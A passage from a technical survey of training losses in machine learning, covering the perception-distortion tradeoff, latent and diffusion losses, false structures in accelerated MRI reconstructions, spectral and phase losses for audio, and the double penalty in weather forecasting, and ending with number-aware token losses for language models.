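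Middle and late layers usually matched the human judgments in this comparison best, which appears to conflict with the eigen-distortion experiments in the previous section, where early layers of VGG16 predicted human sensitivity better than deep ones. A likely explanation is that the judgments covered distortions chosen in advance, while the eigen-distortion experiments searched for the changes that each layer responds to least. Training against a loss is more like that search. A deep layer that ranks ordinary distortions well may therefore still need a pixel or early-layer term beside it, to correct colours and fine patterns that it barely responds to.

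### Adversarial losses and the perception-distortion tradeoff

For an adversarial loss, developers train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the first network's outputs from real images. The first network trains to make the discriminator fail. The pair is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The representation φ is now the discriminator's, and it changes throughout training. An adversarial loss penalises anything that reveals an output as artificial, including blur, but it accepts any realistic mistake. A sharp photograph of the wrong person could score perfectly. For restoration, developers therefore usually add it to a loss that compares the output with the target:

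$$L = L_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, explain why the two terms pull in different directions. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between restored images and their originals. Perceptual quality, in their definition, ignores the originals and measures how far the distribution of restored images is from the distribution of natural ones. If the two distributions are the same, even a perfect observer could only guess which images are real. The best quality available at a distortion of at most D is

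$$P(D)=\min\ d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

where Δ is the measure of dissimilarity between an original X and its restoration X̂, d is a distance between distributions, and lower values of P mean better quality. The theorem states that P(D) never rises as D rises. An algorithm at the limit can therefore reduce its distortion only if its images stay equally realistic or become less so. For most common choices of d, the curve is also convex, which makes the last improvements in distortion the most costly in realism. The theorem covers every distortion measure, including SSIM and distances between network features.

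Two further theorems make it hard to rely on the curve being flat, in which case there would be no conflict. They apply when damage to an image, such as noise or lost resolution, cannot be undone with certainty. If only one algorithm minimises the distortion, an arbitrarily small change in the images or the damage can make its outputs unrealistic. If several algorithms tie, as can happen when φ erases some differences, at least one of them produces the wrong distribution. So no distortion measure can guarantee realistic images across different tasks and noise levels.

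Blau and Michaeli also show that an algorithm can have perfect perceptual quality with a mean squared error of at most 2D_min, where D_min is the lowest possible mean squared error. Its PSNR is then at most 3 decibels lower than that of the lowest-error algorithm. The algorithm can do this by picking at random from the possible originals, in proportion to how likely each is given the damaged image. The true image and the random pick are then independent draws from the same distribution, whose variance is D_min on average. The expected squared difference between the two is the sum of their variances, 2D_min.

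The previous section's example of a white pixel equally likely to be in any of four places reaches this limit. The expected squared error is 0.75 for the grey smear and 1.5 for a sharp pixel. If the algorithm chooses the place at random, its pictures as a group are indistinguishable from real ones, but it puts the pixel in the wrong place three times out of four.

In an experiment on noisy pictures of digits, Blau and Michaeli trained a GAN with different values of λ. As λ increased, the outputs became sharper but less accurate. They also compared 16 published methods for enlarging photographs, using six distortion measures and an automatic score for realism. No method had both the lowest distortion and the best realism on any of the six measures, and among the methods that came closest, the more realistic ones had more distortion. This held even when distortion was measured with VGG features,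 although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture the content of an image. The pattern matches the theorem's prediction, but the realism score only approximates human judgment, and 16 methods cannot show where the theoretical limit lies.

*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended the idea to compression, where a limit on the number of bits adds a third constraint. Adversarial losses suit photographs and video, where viewers want plausible texture and won't rely on the details, but they are risky when someone will treat those details as evidence. The review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* cites 2018 work by Cohen and colleagues in which distribution-matching losses led networks to add false features when translating one type of medical image into another.

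### The latent space of an autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns the latent back into an image. Many image generators train entirely on latents. The developer first trains the autoencoder and freezes it, then trains the generator with a squared error between predicted and true latents. In a common design, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, becomes a latent of 4,096 numbers, which saves a great deal of computation.

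The latent loss penalises differences between images in proportion to how strongly each one changes the latent, so it does not penalise differences that the encoder discards. If two images have the same latent, the decoder turns both into the same picture, so a generator that predicted every latent perfectly would still reproduce the decoder's errors. To correct those errors, the developer has to change the autoencoder or work in pixels.

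The autoencoder's own loss therefore matters too. Li and He's *Back to Basics* (2025) notes that latent generators usually depend on autoencoders trained with perceptual and adversarial losses. Any detail the autoencoder learned to blur or invent under those losses is already set when the generator starts training. Latent generators nevertheless have some of the best published FID scores on ImageNet. FID is the Fréchet distance between the network features of generated and real images, and lower is better. (A later section covers training on Fréchet distances in several feature spaces.) In Li and He's comparison at 256 by 256 pixels, the best latent model had an FID of 1.13 and their best pixel model 1.82. The latent model also used DINOv2, a network trained on other images.

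Latents are a reasonable choice for pictures that people will view at normal size. Before using them for anything else, a developer can pass real images through the encoder and decoder alone and check the details that matter, such as small print or distant faces. Any errors this introduces will limit what the finished system can do.

### What a diffusion model predicts and where its loss compares it

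Most latent generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new ones by starting from pure noise. Their usual loss is squared error, so a single prediction from a very noisy image is a blurry average of the possible originals. Generation avoids this blur by removing the noise in many small steps, which narrow down the possibilities until their average is a sharp image.

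Li and He separate two choices that earlier work often treated together. For a clean image x and random noise ε, the network receives the mixture

$$z_t = t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$$

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network can output an estimate of x, of ε, or of the velocity v = x − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the image. This choice is the prediction space. Because z_t and t are known, any one of the three estimates determines the other two, so the loss can compare a different quantity from the one the network outputs. That second choice is the loss space.

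Suppose the network predicts x and the loss compares velocities. The true velocity is (x − z_t)/(1 − t), and the predicted one is the same expression with the predicted image x_θ in place of x. When the loss subtracts them, z_t cancels:

$$\|v_\theta-v\|^2=\frac{1}{(1-t)^2}\,\|x_\theta-x\|^2$$

The velocity loss is therefore the ordinary image loss with a weight that depends on the noise level. The weight is about 1.2 at t = 0.1 and 100 at t = 0.9, so errors in nearly clean images count much more than errors in noisy ones. Li and He keep the denominator 1 − t at 0.05 or above, which limits the weight to 400.

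*Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (Kim, 2026) collects the corresponding weights for all nine combinations. For a given network output, changing the loss space multiplies the error at each noise level by the same number for every pixel. This erases no errors between t = 0 and t = 1, so the blind directions described in the previous section do not change. The ideal prediction also stays the same.

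The weights still affect a real network, which cannot be perfect at every noise level. Kim trained a network without a compression step to output clean images, using small photographs. Switching from the image loss to the noise loss improved its FID from 11.79 to 2.20, even though its average squared error on clean images fell by less than 1%. But the best weighting varies. In a different network with strong compression, trained on larger images and also outputting clean images, the noise loss gave the worst FID of the three losses.

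Changing what the network outputs can have a much larger effect. Li and He trained a Transformer that processes each image in patches of 768 numbers, and obtained these FID scores:

| Loss compares | Network predicts image | Network predicts noise | Network predicts velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 10.14 | 379.21 | 107.55 |
| Noise | 10.45 | 394.58 | 126.88 |
| Velocity | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |

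Only the networks that predicted the image worked, whichever loss they used. With smaller images and patches of 48 numbers, all nine combinations worked and scored between 3.46 and 6.20. Li and He attribute the difference to the structure of natural images. Their pixels depend on one another so much that a network can describe a 768-number patch with far fewer numbers. Noise has no such structure, so a network that predicts it has to carry all 768 values.

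Kim derives a lower bound from this explanation. Suppose the first layer of a network reduces D numbers to m by a linear formula. The m numbers contain no information about independent noise in the D − m lost directions, so no later layer can recover it. If the noise has variance 1, the total squared error in predicting it is at least D − m. The same bound applies to predicting velocity, which contains the noise. Predicting the clean image can avoid this bound if the m numbers preserve the few directions along which images vary. In a test with D = 768 and m = 128, the theory gives a minimum error of 0.833 per number, and the network that predicted noise had an error of 0.834. Changing its loss space made no difference because a loss cannot restore information the first layer has dropped, just as a latent loss cannot restore what an encoder has dropped.

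Compression does not fully explain the differences in image quality. When Kim removed it and trained for longer, the squared errors on clean images came much closer together, at 0.022 for image prediction, 0.026 for velocity and 0.043 for noise. The respective FID scores were still far apart, at 5.7, 140.6 and 330.6. This is probably partly because converting a noise prediction into a velocity greatly magnifies its errors when t is small, but Kim does not explain the poor result for velocity prediction. For a network that compresses large patches, the evidence supports predicting the image and then choosing the loss space as a way to set the weights.

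### False structures in medical scans

In medical imaging, a good average score can hide a small error. MRI scans are slow because the scanner measures the frequencies of an image one line at a time. Measuring a quarter of the lines makes a scan about four times faster, but a network then has to fill in the missing information. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a public competition on this task with 7,299 brain scans. The organisers kept the full data from 894 of them for the final evaluation.

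Eight groups submitted 19 entries across three tracks: fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. The organisers used SSIM to choose three finalists in each track. Six radiologists then compared the finalists' images of 18 cases with the full scans and ranked the finalists' images by how well they showed disease. The radiologists did not know which team had produced each image.

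| Track and team | Average SSIM | Average rank from radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold: AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| Fourfold: ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| Fourfold: Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| Eightfold: AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| Eightfold: ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| Eightfold: Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |

SSIM worked well for picking the winner but was less useful for deciding whether an image was safe to use. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating. But several radiologists said that none of the images in the eightfold and new-scanner tracks would be acceptable, although the eightfold finalists averaged an SSIM of at least 0.942.

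The radiologists also found false structures in the images. One network drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added a false groove or vessel on the brain's surface. In other cases, networks turned an abnormality into something that looked like normal anatomy. These images had high SSIM scores.

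A false vessel can have little effect on a slice's average SSIM. Suppose the vessel covers 3 by 30 pixels in a slice of 320 by 320, and SSIM uses windows of 7 by 7 pixels. The vessel falls within about 320 of the roughly 100,000 windows. Even if SSIM dropped from 1 to 0 in all of them, the slice's average would fall by only about 0.003, which is less than the gap between first and second place in the fourfold track.

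SSIM gave a lot of weight to faint noise in the air around the head in the reference images, which had no medical value. One team set this background almost to zero and lost about 0.3 of SSIM. SSIM compares relative brightness, so a window of zeros scores badly against a window of faint noise. In the previous year's competition, one entrant had trained a separate model to put the noise back.

All five teams that reached a final had trained their networks on SSIM or on a loss that included a version of it. The organisers' first-stage score therefore missed the same errors as the training losses, and the radiologists provided the only independent check. Their rankings agreed only partly, scoring 0.457 in the fourfold track and 0.386 in the eightfold track on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Muckley and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to two teams whose images were almost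 equally good.

Later work has found similar problems. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, a network raised the SSIM of fourfold-accelerated scans from 0.68, for a basic reconstruction, to 0.78, but diagnostic performance was still reduced. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, warns that small, faint lesions can become harder to see at very low radiation doses even when overall noise measurements look good. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* and concluded that current evaluation practice cannot establish that these methods are safe for diagnosis. They criticise image scores and also reader studies, many of which mainly measure whether readers agree with one another.

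People cannot always spot the errors without a full scan for comparison. Kc (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, notes that doctors can often recognise the artefacts of older methods as imaging errors, but that an image in which a network has added or removed structures can look like real anatomy. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows that imperceptible changes to the input can make a network invent structures. These changes were deliberate, but the paper concludes that ordinary noise could have the same effect.

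A different loss can correct some of these errors but not all of them. Different originals can produce the same measurements, a limit that the previous section described for seismic imaging and that *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) also finds in MRI. A developer can calculate the measurements that a reconstructed image would have produced and compare them with the real ones. This comparison can reveal a false or missing detail only if the detail affects the measurements. To test how much this matters, the researchers pasted realistic details into brain scans so that they barely changed the measurements. A standard network returned almost the same image as before, without the added details. If a real lesion changed the measurements as little, the scanner would have to measure more lines to show it reliably.

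## Choosing between time and frequency for audio, weather and other signals

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 44,100 per second, that measure air pressure over time. A loss can compare two recordings number by number, much as a pixel loss compares images, or it can compare the strengths of their frequencies. The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat timing errors.

Suppose that at one frequency the target has magnitude A and phase α, and the output has magnitude B and phase β. The squared difference between them is

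$$|Ae^{i\alpha}-Be^{i\beta}|^2=(A-B)^2+2AB\,\big(1-\cos(\alpha-\beta)\big)$$

The first term is the error in strength and the second is the error in timing. By Parseval's theorem, summing both terms over all frequencies gives the squared error on the waveform, so a waveform loss includes both.

The timing term can be large for errors that nobody hears. If the target is a steady 1,000 hertz tone with a magnitude of 1, outputting the same tone half a millisecond late, which is half a cycle, gives an error of 4, while outputting silence gives an error of 1. Any delay between a sixth and five sixths of a cycle gives a larger error than silence. Turian and Henry (2020), in *I'm Sorry for Your Loss*, note that the starting phase of an isolated tone is imperceptible.

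Comparing only the magnitudes removes the timing term, but the magnitudes of a whole recording do not show when each note occurs. Developers therefore use the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and transforms each one. The STFT magnitudes form a spectrogram. The order of the windows preserves the rough timing, and the loss ignores the phases within each window.

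The length of the window involves a tradeoff. At 44,100 samples per second, a window of 2,048 samples lasts 46 milliseconds and has frequencies about 22 hertz apart, but it blurs the timing of a click. A window of 64 samples lasts 1.5 milliseconds, but its frequencies are almost 700 hertz apart. A multi-resolution spectral loss avoids choosing by averaging over K window lengths. Abreu, Miranda and Biscainho (2026), in *Efficient Audio Enhancement with a Differentiable Psychoacoustic Loss*, describe a common form, which is essentially

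$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\big\||Y_k|-|\hat Y_k|\big\|}{\big\||Y_k|\big\|}+\text{mean}\,\Big|\log|Y_k|-\log|\hat Y_k|\Big|\right)$$

where Y_k and Ŷ_k are the STFTs of the target and the output at the k-th window length. Loud frequencies dominate the first part. In the second, halving a magnitude costs the same whether the sound is loud or quiet.

Many systems use a mel-spectrogram, which combines neighbouring frequencies into bands that get wider as pitch rises, roughly as human hearing does. A loss computed on these bands misses more errors than one computed on the individual frequencies. *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes as common a set-up that reduces 513 frequencies to 80 bands. This leaves at least 433 independent ways to change the magnitudes without changing any band.

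A spectrogram loss still constrains phase indirectly, because neighbouring windows overlap. If their phases do not fit together, the overlapping parts partly cancel when the software assembles the waveform, and the magnitudes come out wrong. But some changes do not affect the loss, such as reversing the sign of the whole waveform, and a very short delay raises it only slightly.

### Whether the loss leads towards the right pitch

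Even when a loss penalises a wrong pitch, its gradient may not point towards the right one. Turian and Henry tested this with pure tones. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew a target and a candidate tone at random, with pitches between 30 and 4,000 hertz and different volumes. They then copied the candidate and moved the copy's pitch further from the target. A loss passed the trial if it was lower for the original candidate than for the copy, which would happen half the time by chance.

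They shifted the pitch by either 600 cents (half an octave, obvious to anyone with normal hearing) or 30 cents (about a third of a semitone). They also checked the direction of the exact gradient, which training uses.

| Loss compares | Exact gradient | 30 cents | 600 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, one window length | 61.7% | 57.4% | 69.5% |
| Mel-spectrogram, one window length | 51.1% | 47.9% | 58.0% |
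| Spectrograms, six window lengths | 77.1% | 90.5% | 97.8% |
| Logarithms of the same six spectrograms | 53.2% | 66.5% | 87.9% |

The failures occur because the loss compares each frequency only with the same frequency in the target. A steady tone makes a narrow peak in the spectrogram. Once the peaks of two tones no longer overlap, moving one further away does not change the loss. Short windows widen the peaks, so tones further apart still overlap and the loss falls as they move closer together. This explains much of the advantage of using six window lengths.

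Turian and Henry ran the same test on volume, where the six-window loss did little better than chance, at 53% to 55%. When the pitch was wrong, its gradient turned the volume down even if the output was already too quiet, because a quiet tone at the wrong pitch adds less error than a loud one. Taking logarithms raised the accuracy on volume to between 72% and 78% but lowered the accuracy on pitch. Features from a trained network did not solve the problem in general either. With OpenL3, a network trained on sound and pictures from internet video, the accuracy on pitch was 98.9% at 600 cents but 59.4% at 30 cents.

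Real speech and music contain many frequencies at once, so these percentages may not apply to them. The weakness matters most for models that must learn the pitch through training, whereas many models receive the approximate pitch as an input. Turian and Henry suggest that the weakness explains why some systems with spectral losses also rely on a separate pitch-tracking model.

### Phase and adversarial terms in codecs and vocoders

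A vocoder turns a spectrogram, usually a mel-spectrogram, into a waveform, which is the last step in many speech synthesisers. A mel-spectrogram contains no phase information, so many waveforms match the same one. Training the vocoder on the squared error of the waveform would favour the average of these waveforms, in which components that are out of phase cancel.

Recent codecs therefore combine a magnitude loss with adversarial losses. *SpectroStream* (2025) uses a mel-spectrogram loss and discriminators applied to STFTs at six window lengths. *RubatoCodec* (2026) compares mel-spectrograms at eight window lengths, from 0.7 to 93 milliseconds. It uses no adversarial terms in the first 10% of training and adds a perceptual loss, computed on the features of a frozen speech model, only in the last 15%. Abreu and colleagues point out that adversarial terms computed on waveforms penalise phase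 mismatches even when the reconstruction loss compares only magnitudes.

Some vocoders predict magnitudes and phases directly and have a separate loss for phase. Ordinary subtraction is misleading for phase because it is an angle, and 179° and −179° are 2° apart but differ by 358 as numbers. *BinauralVAE* (Zerkowski and Velho, 2026) reports that when a network was trained on the squared error of raw phases, its predictions collapsed to a nearly flat average. If every angle is equally likely, the mean of the numbers is 0°, which is no better a guess than any other angle.

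Li and colleagues avoid the problem by removing whole turns from the difference x between two phases:

$$f(x)=\left|\,x-2\pi\,\text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{2\pi}\right)\right|$$

They apply this function to the phases themselves and to the changes in phase between neighbouring windows and frequencies. *Prosody-Guided Harmonic Attention for Phase-Coherent Neural Vocoding in the Complex Spectrum* (Al-Radhi, Larbi and colleagues, 2026) instead scales every STFT coefficient to length 1 before taking the squared difference. This leaves 2(1 − cos(α − β)), which is the timing term from the formula above without the factor AB. A phase error at an almost silent frequency, which nobody would hear, therefore counts as much as one at the loudest frequency.

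Li and colleagues' full recipe also compares mel-spectrograms, log magnitudes, and the real and imaginary parts of the STFT. *High-Fidelity Binarized Neural Vocoder* (2026) uses the same kinds of terms, and both add adversarial losses and a consistency loss. The consistency loss is necessary because overlapping windows share samples, so most combinations of magnitudes and phases are not the STFT of any real waveform. This loss converts the predicted STFT into a waveform and back, and penalises any change.

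Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and retrain it, give some idea of which terms matter. In *PhaseGAN*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a vocoder without target phases. One network predicts the magnitudes and a second generates phases to go with them, using a spectral loss at three window lengths and an adversarial loss. Twenty listeners rated how natural the speech sounded on a scale from 1 to 5.

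| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Both losses | 4.26 |
| Without the adversarial loss | 3.74 |
| Without the spectral loss | 3.59 |

Two older vocoders that train on target phases, APNet2 and FreeV, scored 3.87 and 4.02. PhaseGAN's result shows that good speech is possible without a phase loss, at least for the single speaker whose recordings all these systems trained on. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a phase loss, because the architectures also differ.

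Results for music suggest the opposite. In *Back to Ear*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on stereo music and report that removing its phase losses made the sound less clear and added a noise like an electric current. They give no listener ratings for this comparison. Li and colleagues found that a phase loss comparing each phase with all eight of its neighbours in time and frequency, instead of one in each direction, raised PESQ from 3.76 to 3.89. PESQ is an automatic score of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. They did not test a version without a phase loss.

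The architecture can matter as much as the loss. In *Rethinking the Joint Estimation of Magnitude and Phase*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why the vocoder APNet2 fails on recordings of 2,456 speakers while a similar one, Vocos, works well. Switching one version of APNet2 to Vocos's losses raised its PESQ, a measure of speech quality, from 1.53 to 2.56. Vocos, which uses the same layers for magnitude and phase, reached 3.49. The change of losses also raised an automatically predicted listener rating from 1.33 to 1.89, and the shared layers accounted for the rest of the rise to 3.36.

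Ignoring more than phase can also make a loss more effective. Abreu and colleagues built a loss from a model of hearing that accounts for masking, in which one sound changes how people perceive another close to it in time or pitch. In restoring heavily compressed MP3 music, listeners rated the results 52% higher when this loss replaced the spectrogram losses than when it was used alongside them.

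### The double penalty in weather forecasts

In weather forecasts, phase describes where things are. Suppose a forecast predicts a storm of the right strength 200 kilometres too far east. As with the misplaced white pixel, squared error counts the mistake twice, once for the missing storm and once for the false one, so a forecast with no storm would score better. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

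Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show why training on squared error therefore produces forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose the true values Y vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast X varies around the same average with a standard deviation of σ, its amplitude, and the correlation between the two is ρ. The expected squared error is

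$$E[(X-Y)^2]=E[X^2]+E[Y^2]-2E[XY]=\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho$$

The derivative with respect to σ is 2σ − 2ρ, so the error is smallest at σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation (σ = 1) has an error of 0.80. Damping it to σ = 0.6 reduces the error to 0.64 but adds no information about the weather. When ρ is below 0.5, a forecast with σ = 1 has a larger error than predicting average weather everywhere. The delayed tone has the same threshold, because the correlation between two tones of the same frequency is the cosine of their phase difference.

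Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so forecasts of them correlate less with the truth and squared error favours damping them more. Subich and colleagues observed this in a coarse version of GraphCast, a forecasting network that Google DeepMind released in 2023. During training, the strength of its temperature patterns about 400 kilometres across closely followed their correlation with the truth.

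### A squared error that does not reward damping

To remove this incentive, Subich and colleagues first split the squared error by size of feature. They use spherical harmonics, which are waves on a globe that play the same role as Fourier waves in a flat picture. For all waves of size k, let P_k(x) be their total energy in the forecast, P_k(y) their energy in the true weather, and C_k their coherence, a measure of how well the two patterns line up, with 1 for a perfect match. The squared error then equals

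$$\text{MSE}=\sum_k\Big(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\Big)^2+2\sqrt{P_k(x)\,P_k(y)}\,\big(1-C_k\big)$$

As in the formula for a single tone, the first term compares strengths and the second compares positions. Damping the forecast lowers P_k(x), which makes every error of position cheaper. The adjusted loss changes only the factor in front of the position error:

$$\text{AMSE}=\sum_k\Big(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\Big)^2+2\max\!\big(P_k(x),P_k(y)\big)\,\big(1-C_k\big)$$

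This factor cannot fall below the energy of the true weather, so damping no longer brings a discount. Making the forecast too strong raises the factor. At a coherence of 0.6, the two losses rank the possible amplitudes differently:

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (damped) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 (realistic) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 (too strong) | 1.00 | 1.19 |

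For any coherence below 1, the adjusted loss is smallest at the true amplitude. A larger fixed weight on the small scales could not move the minimum there, just as it cannot remove blur from images.

However, the adjusted loss does not guarantee a weather map that could occur. Suppose a storm is equally likely to be in one of two distant places. The mean of the two outcomes has a half-strength storm in each place. A model trained with the adjusted loss would tend to predict roughly the same pattern with its energy restored, giving two storms, each at about 70% of full strength.

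Subich and colleagues used the loss to further train the published version of GraphCast. The model divides the globe into cells a quarter of a degree wide and predicts 83 quantities for each, six hours ahead. To forecast later days, it takes its own predictions as input. The additional training started with single six-hour steps and gradually extended to 12 steps, or three days. It took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, whereas similar models need about a year to train from scratch.

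The paper reports that the effective resolution, the finest scale at which forecasts behave realistically, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometres. The improvement is real, but its size depends on how effective resolution is defined, and the two figures use different definitions. The first is the scale at which the original model's five-day forecasts have lost a quarter of their energy. The new model does not lose energy in this way, so the second is the scale below which its long forecasts contain too much energy.

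The difference between the models also shows up in the strength of storms. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both models predicted the position five days ahead to within about 125 kilometres, but the original model's storm was unrealistically weak. Across the tropical cyclones in that summer's forecasts, the original model increasingly underestimated intensity at longer ranges, while the new one stayed about as accurate as the weather analyses it had trained on. The two models' position errors were equivalent.

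To check that the new model was not simply adding noise, Subich and colleagues pooled nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and all predicted the same moment. They scored each group with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

Here y is the true value, and X and X′ are two different forecasts from the group. The CRPS improves when forecasts are closer to the truth and when they differ more from one another. With the adjusted loss, it improved for most quantities and time ranges, but part of the gain came from the extra training. For a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns 7.5 days ahead, it fell from 162.5 to 153.3 with the adjusted loss and to 155.7 with the same extra training on plain squared error. Training on absolute error gave the best CRPS in 8 of 12 comparisons and the adjusted loss in the other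 4, but the forecasts trained on absolute error remained too smooth.

Some results got worse:

- CRPS for rain and snow increased at short ranges. Subich and colleagues explain that precipitation is patchy and never negative, so splitting it into waves suits it poorly.
- CRPS for winds about 1.5 kilometres above sea level, 2.5 days ahead, rose from 0.823 to 0.832.
- The average of the nine forecasts was less accurate at short ranges, though it improved at long ones.
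- Long forecasts had too much fine detail. A version trained only on single steps had this problem more severely and was less accurate at every scale in long forecasts.

### Sharp single forecasts or ensembles

Smoothness is a fault only if the forecast is meant to look like real weather. If the goal is the lowest expected squared error, the smooth mean is the best forecast, and sharpening it adds error. On this view, a forecaster who wants realistic detail should produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one possible outcome.

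Subich and colleagues call this the conventional wisdom and cite two systems that produce varied forecasts from random noise. GenCast is a diffusion model, and AIFS-CRPS is trained on CRPS, which rewards variety, unlike squared error, which rewards averaging. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit or miss a town. If every ensemble member predicts half a storm, the expected CRPS is 0.5. It improves to 0.25 if half the members predict a full storm and half predict none.

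CRPS computed separately at each place misses errors in how places vary together, though. Suppose the storm will hit exactly one of two towns. An ensemble in which half the members show storms in both towns and the rest show none scores as well as one in which every member shows a single storm, split evenly between the towns. Good probabilities at each place therefore do not ensure that any individual map is realistic.

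Subich and colleagues argue that sharpness and the quality of an ensemble are separate problems. Traditional forecasting models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, so each forecast is plausible by itself, and meteorologists build ensembles by varying the starting conditions. They also cite Mahesh and colleagues, who combined 29 separately trained networks into an ensemble with reliable probabilities, even though every member was too smooth.

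The better choice depends on how people will use the forecast. For tomorrow's average temperature, the smooth forecast has the smaller expected error. But a smooth forecast of the peak wind in a hurricane can be dangerously low, so a sharp forecast is more useful there, provided nobody relies on the exact position of its small features. An ensemble serves both purposes if its members are realistic, because users can average the members or count how many exceed a dangerous wind speed.

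### When a loss can leave out phase

A loss can omit phase if shifting the waves in time or space does not affect the output's usefulness and some other part of the training keeps the phases from becoming arbitrary. Speech from a single loudspeaker usually meets both conditions, because small delays are inaudible, and overlapping windows and an adversarial loss keep the phases compatible with one another.

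Preserving phase may even be a drawback in codes that a language model will use to generate speech. *LLM-Codec* (Chung, Chen and Lee, 2026) lists phase among the fine details that a faithful codec preserves and that make the codes harder to predict, though they have little to do with the words.

A loss must preserve information about phase when two signals have to line up. People locate sounds partly by tiny differences in arrival time between the ears, which Zerkowski and Velho put at the scale of microseconds. A mel-spectrogram with 46-millisecond windows cannot represent these differences, though it preserves differences in loudness. To keep them, the loss must preserve the phase difference between the two channels, but not their absolute phase, because delaying both equally would be harmless. Noise cancellation does require absolute phase, because a sound cancels another only if its waves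 are exactly opposite.

A loss for weather forecasts needs to include phase at the scales where position is both important and predictable. It can penalize errors in small features less strictly many days ahead. NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network, trains partly on squared error between smoothed maps and partly on the energy of the fine scales, without their phase. Subich and colleagues caution that the model's physical equations may account for some of its sharpness. Where position matters but is uncertain, a loss without phase would miss position errors, so the adjusted loss or an ensemble is a better choice.

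A developer can test the first condition before training by changing the phases of real signals in ways that barely affect the proposed loss, then giving the results to the people or programs that will use them. For a stereo recording, delaying one channel by half a millisecond would be enough. If listeners hear the singer move to one side, the loss has to compare the timing of the two channels.

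## Choosing between tokens and meaning for text

A spectrogram loss can ignore small delays because listeners do not notice them. An equivalent loss for text would ignore harmless changes of wording but penalise changes of meaning. Cross-entropy does not distinguish between them, because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to the exact token that came next in the training text.

Numbers are a simple example. Suppose the correct text is "18 degrees" and, after the 1, the model gives the digit 8 a probability of 0.5. The loss at that position is 0.693 whether the other half of the probability is on 9 or on 1, although 19 degrees is much closer to 18 than 11 is.

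### Comparing digits by value

To make distant digits cost more than nearby ones, Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a number token loss to the cross-entropy. It applies only where the correct token is a number. Let y be the correct digit and p_v the probability that the model gives to the digit v. One version of the loss compares y with the average of the predicted digits:

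$$L_{\text{expected value}}=\Big(y-\sum_v p_v\,v\Big)^2$$

The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability would have to move to reach the correct digit:

$$L_{\text{Wasserstein}}=\sum_v p_v\,|y-v|$$

For a correct digit of 8, the losses are:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Expected value | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 8, half on 9 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
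| Half on 8, half on 1 | 0.693 | 12.25 | 3.5 |
| Half on 7, half on 9 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the expected-value version. The average of 7 and 9 is 8, the correct digit, so the loss is zero even though the model gives 8 zero probability. The cross-entropy term would penalise this prediction, but Zausinger and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein version because it does so by itself. They multiply the Wasserstein loss by 0.3 before adding it to the cross-entropy, and computing the combined loss takes about 1% longer.

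One test used a 220-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google language model, trained on more than 25 million maths questions. Adding the Wasserstein version of the loss raised its accuracy from 64% to 75% on the kinds of question it had trained on and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. When a smaller T5 predicted how funny people had found a joke, the loss reduced its typical error from 2.01 to 1.81, about the same as for a T5 with a dedicated numerical output. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a T5 with 3 billion parameters improved from 13.5% to 17.7%. Results on a reading test did not change. In a more recent independent test, *HouseholdBench* (2026) reports that the loss improved two language models' predictions of numbers and probabilities in household economics.

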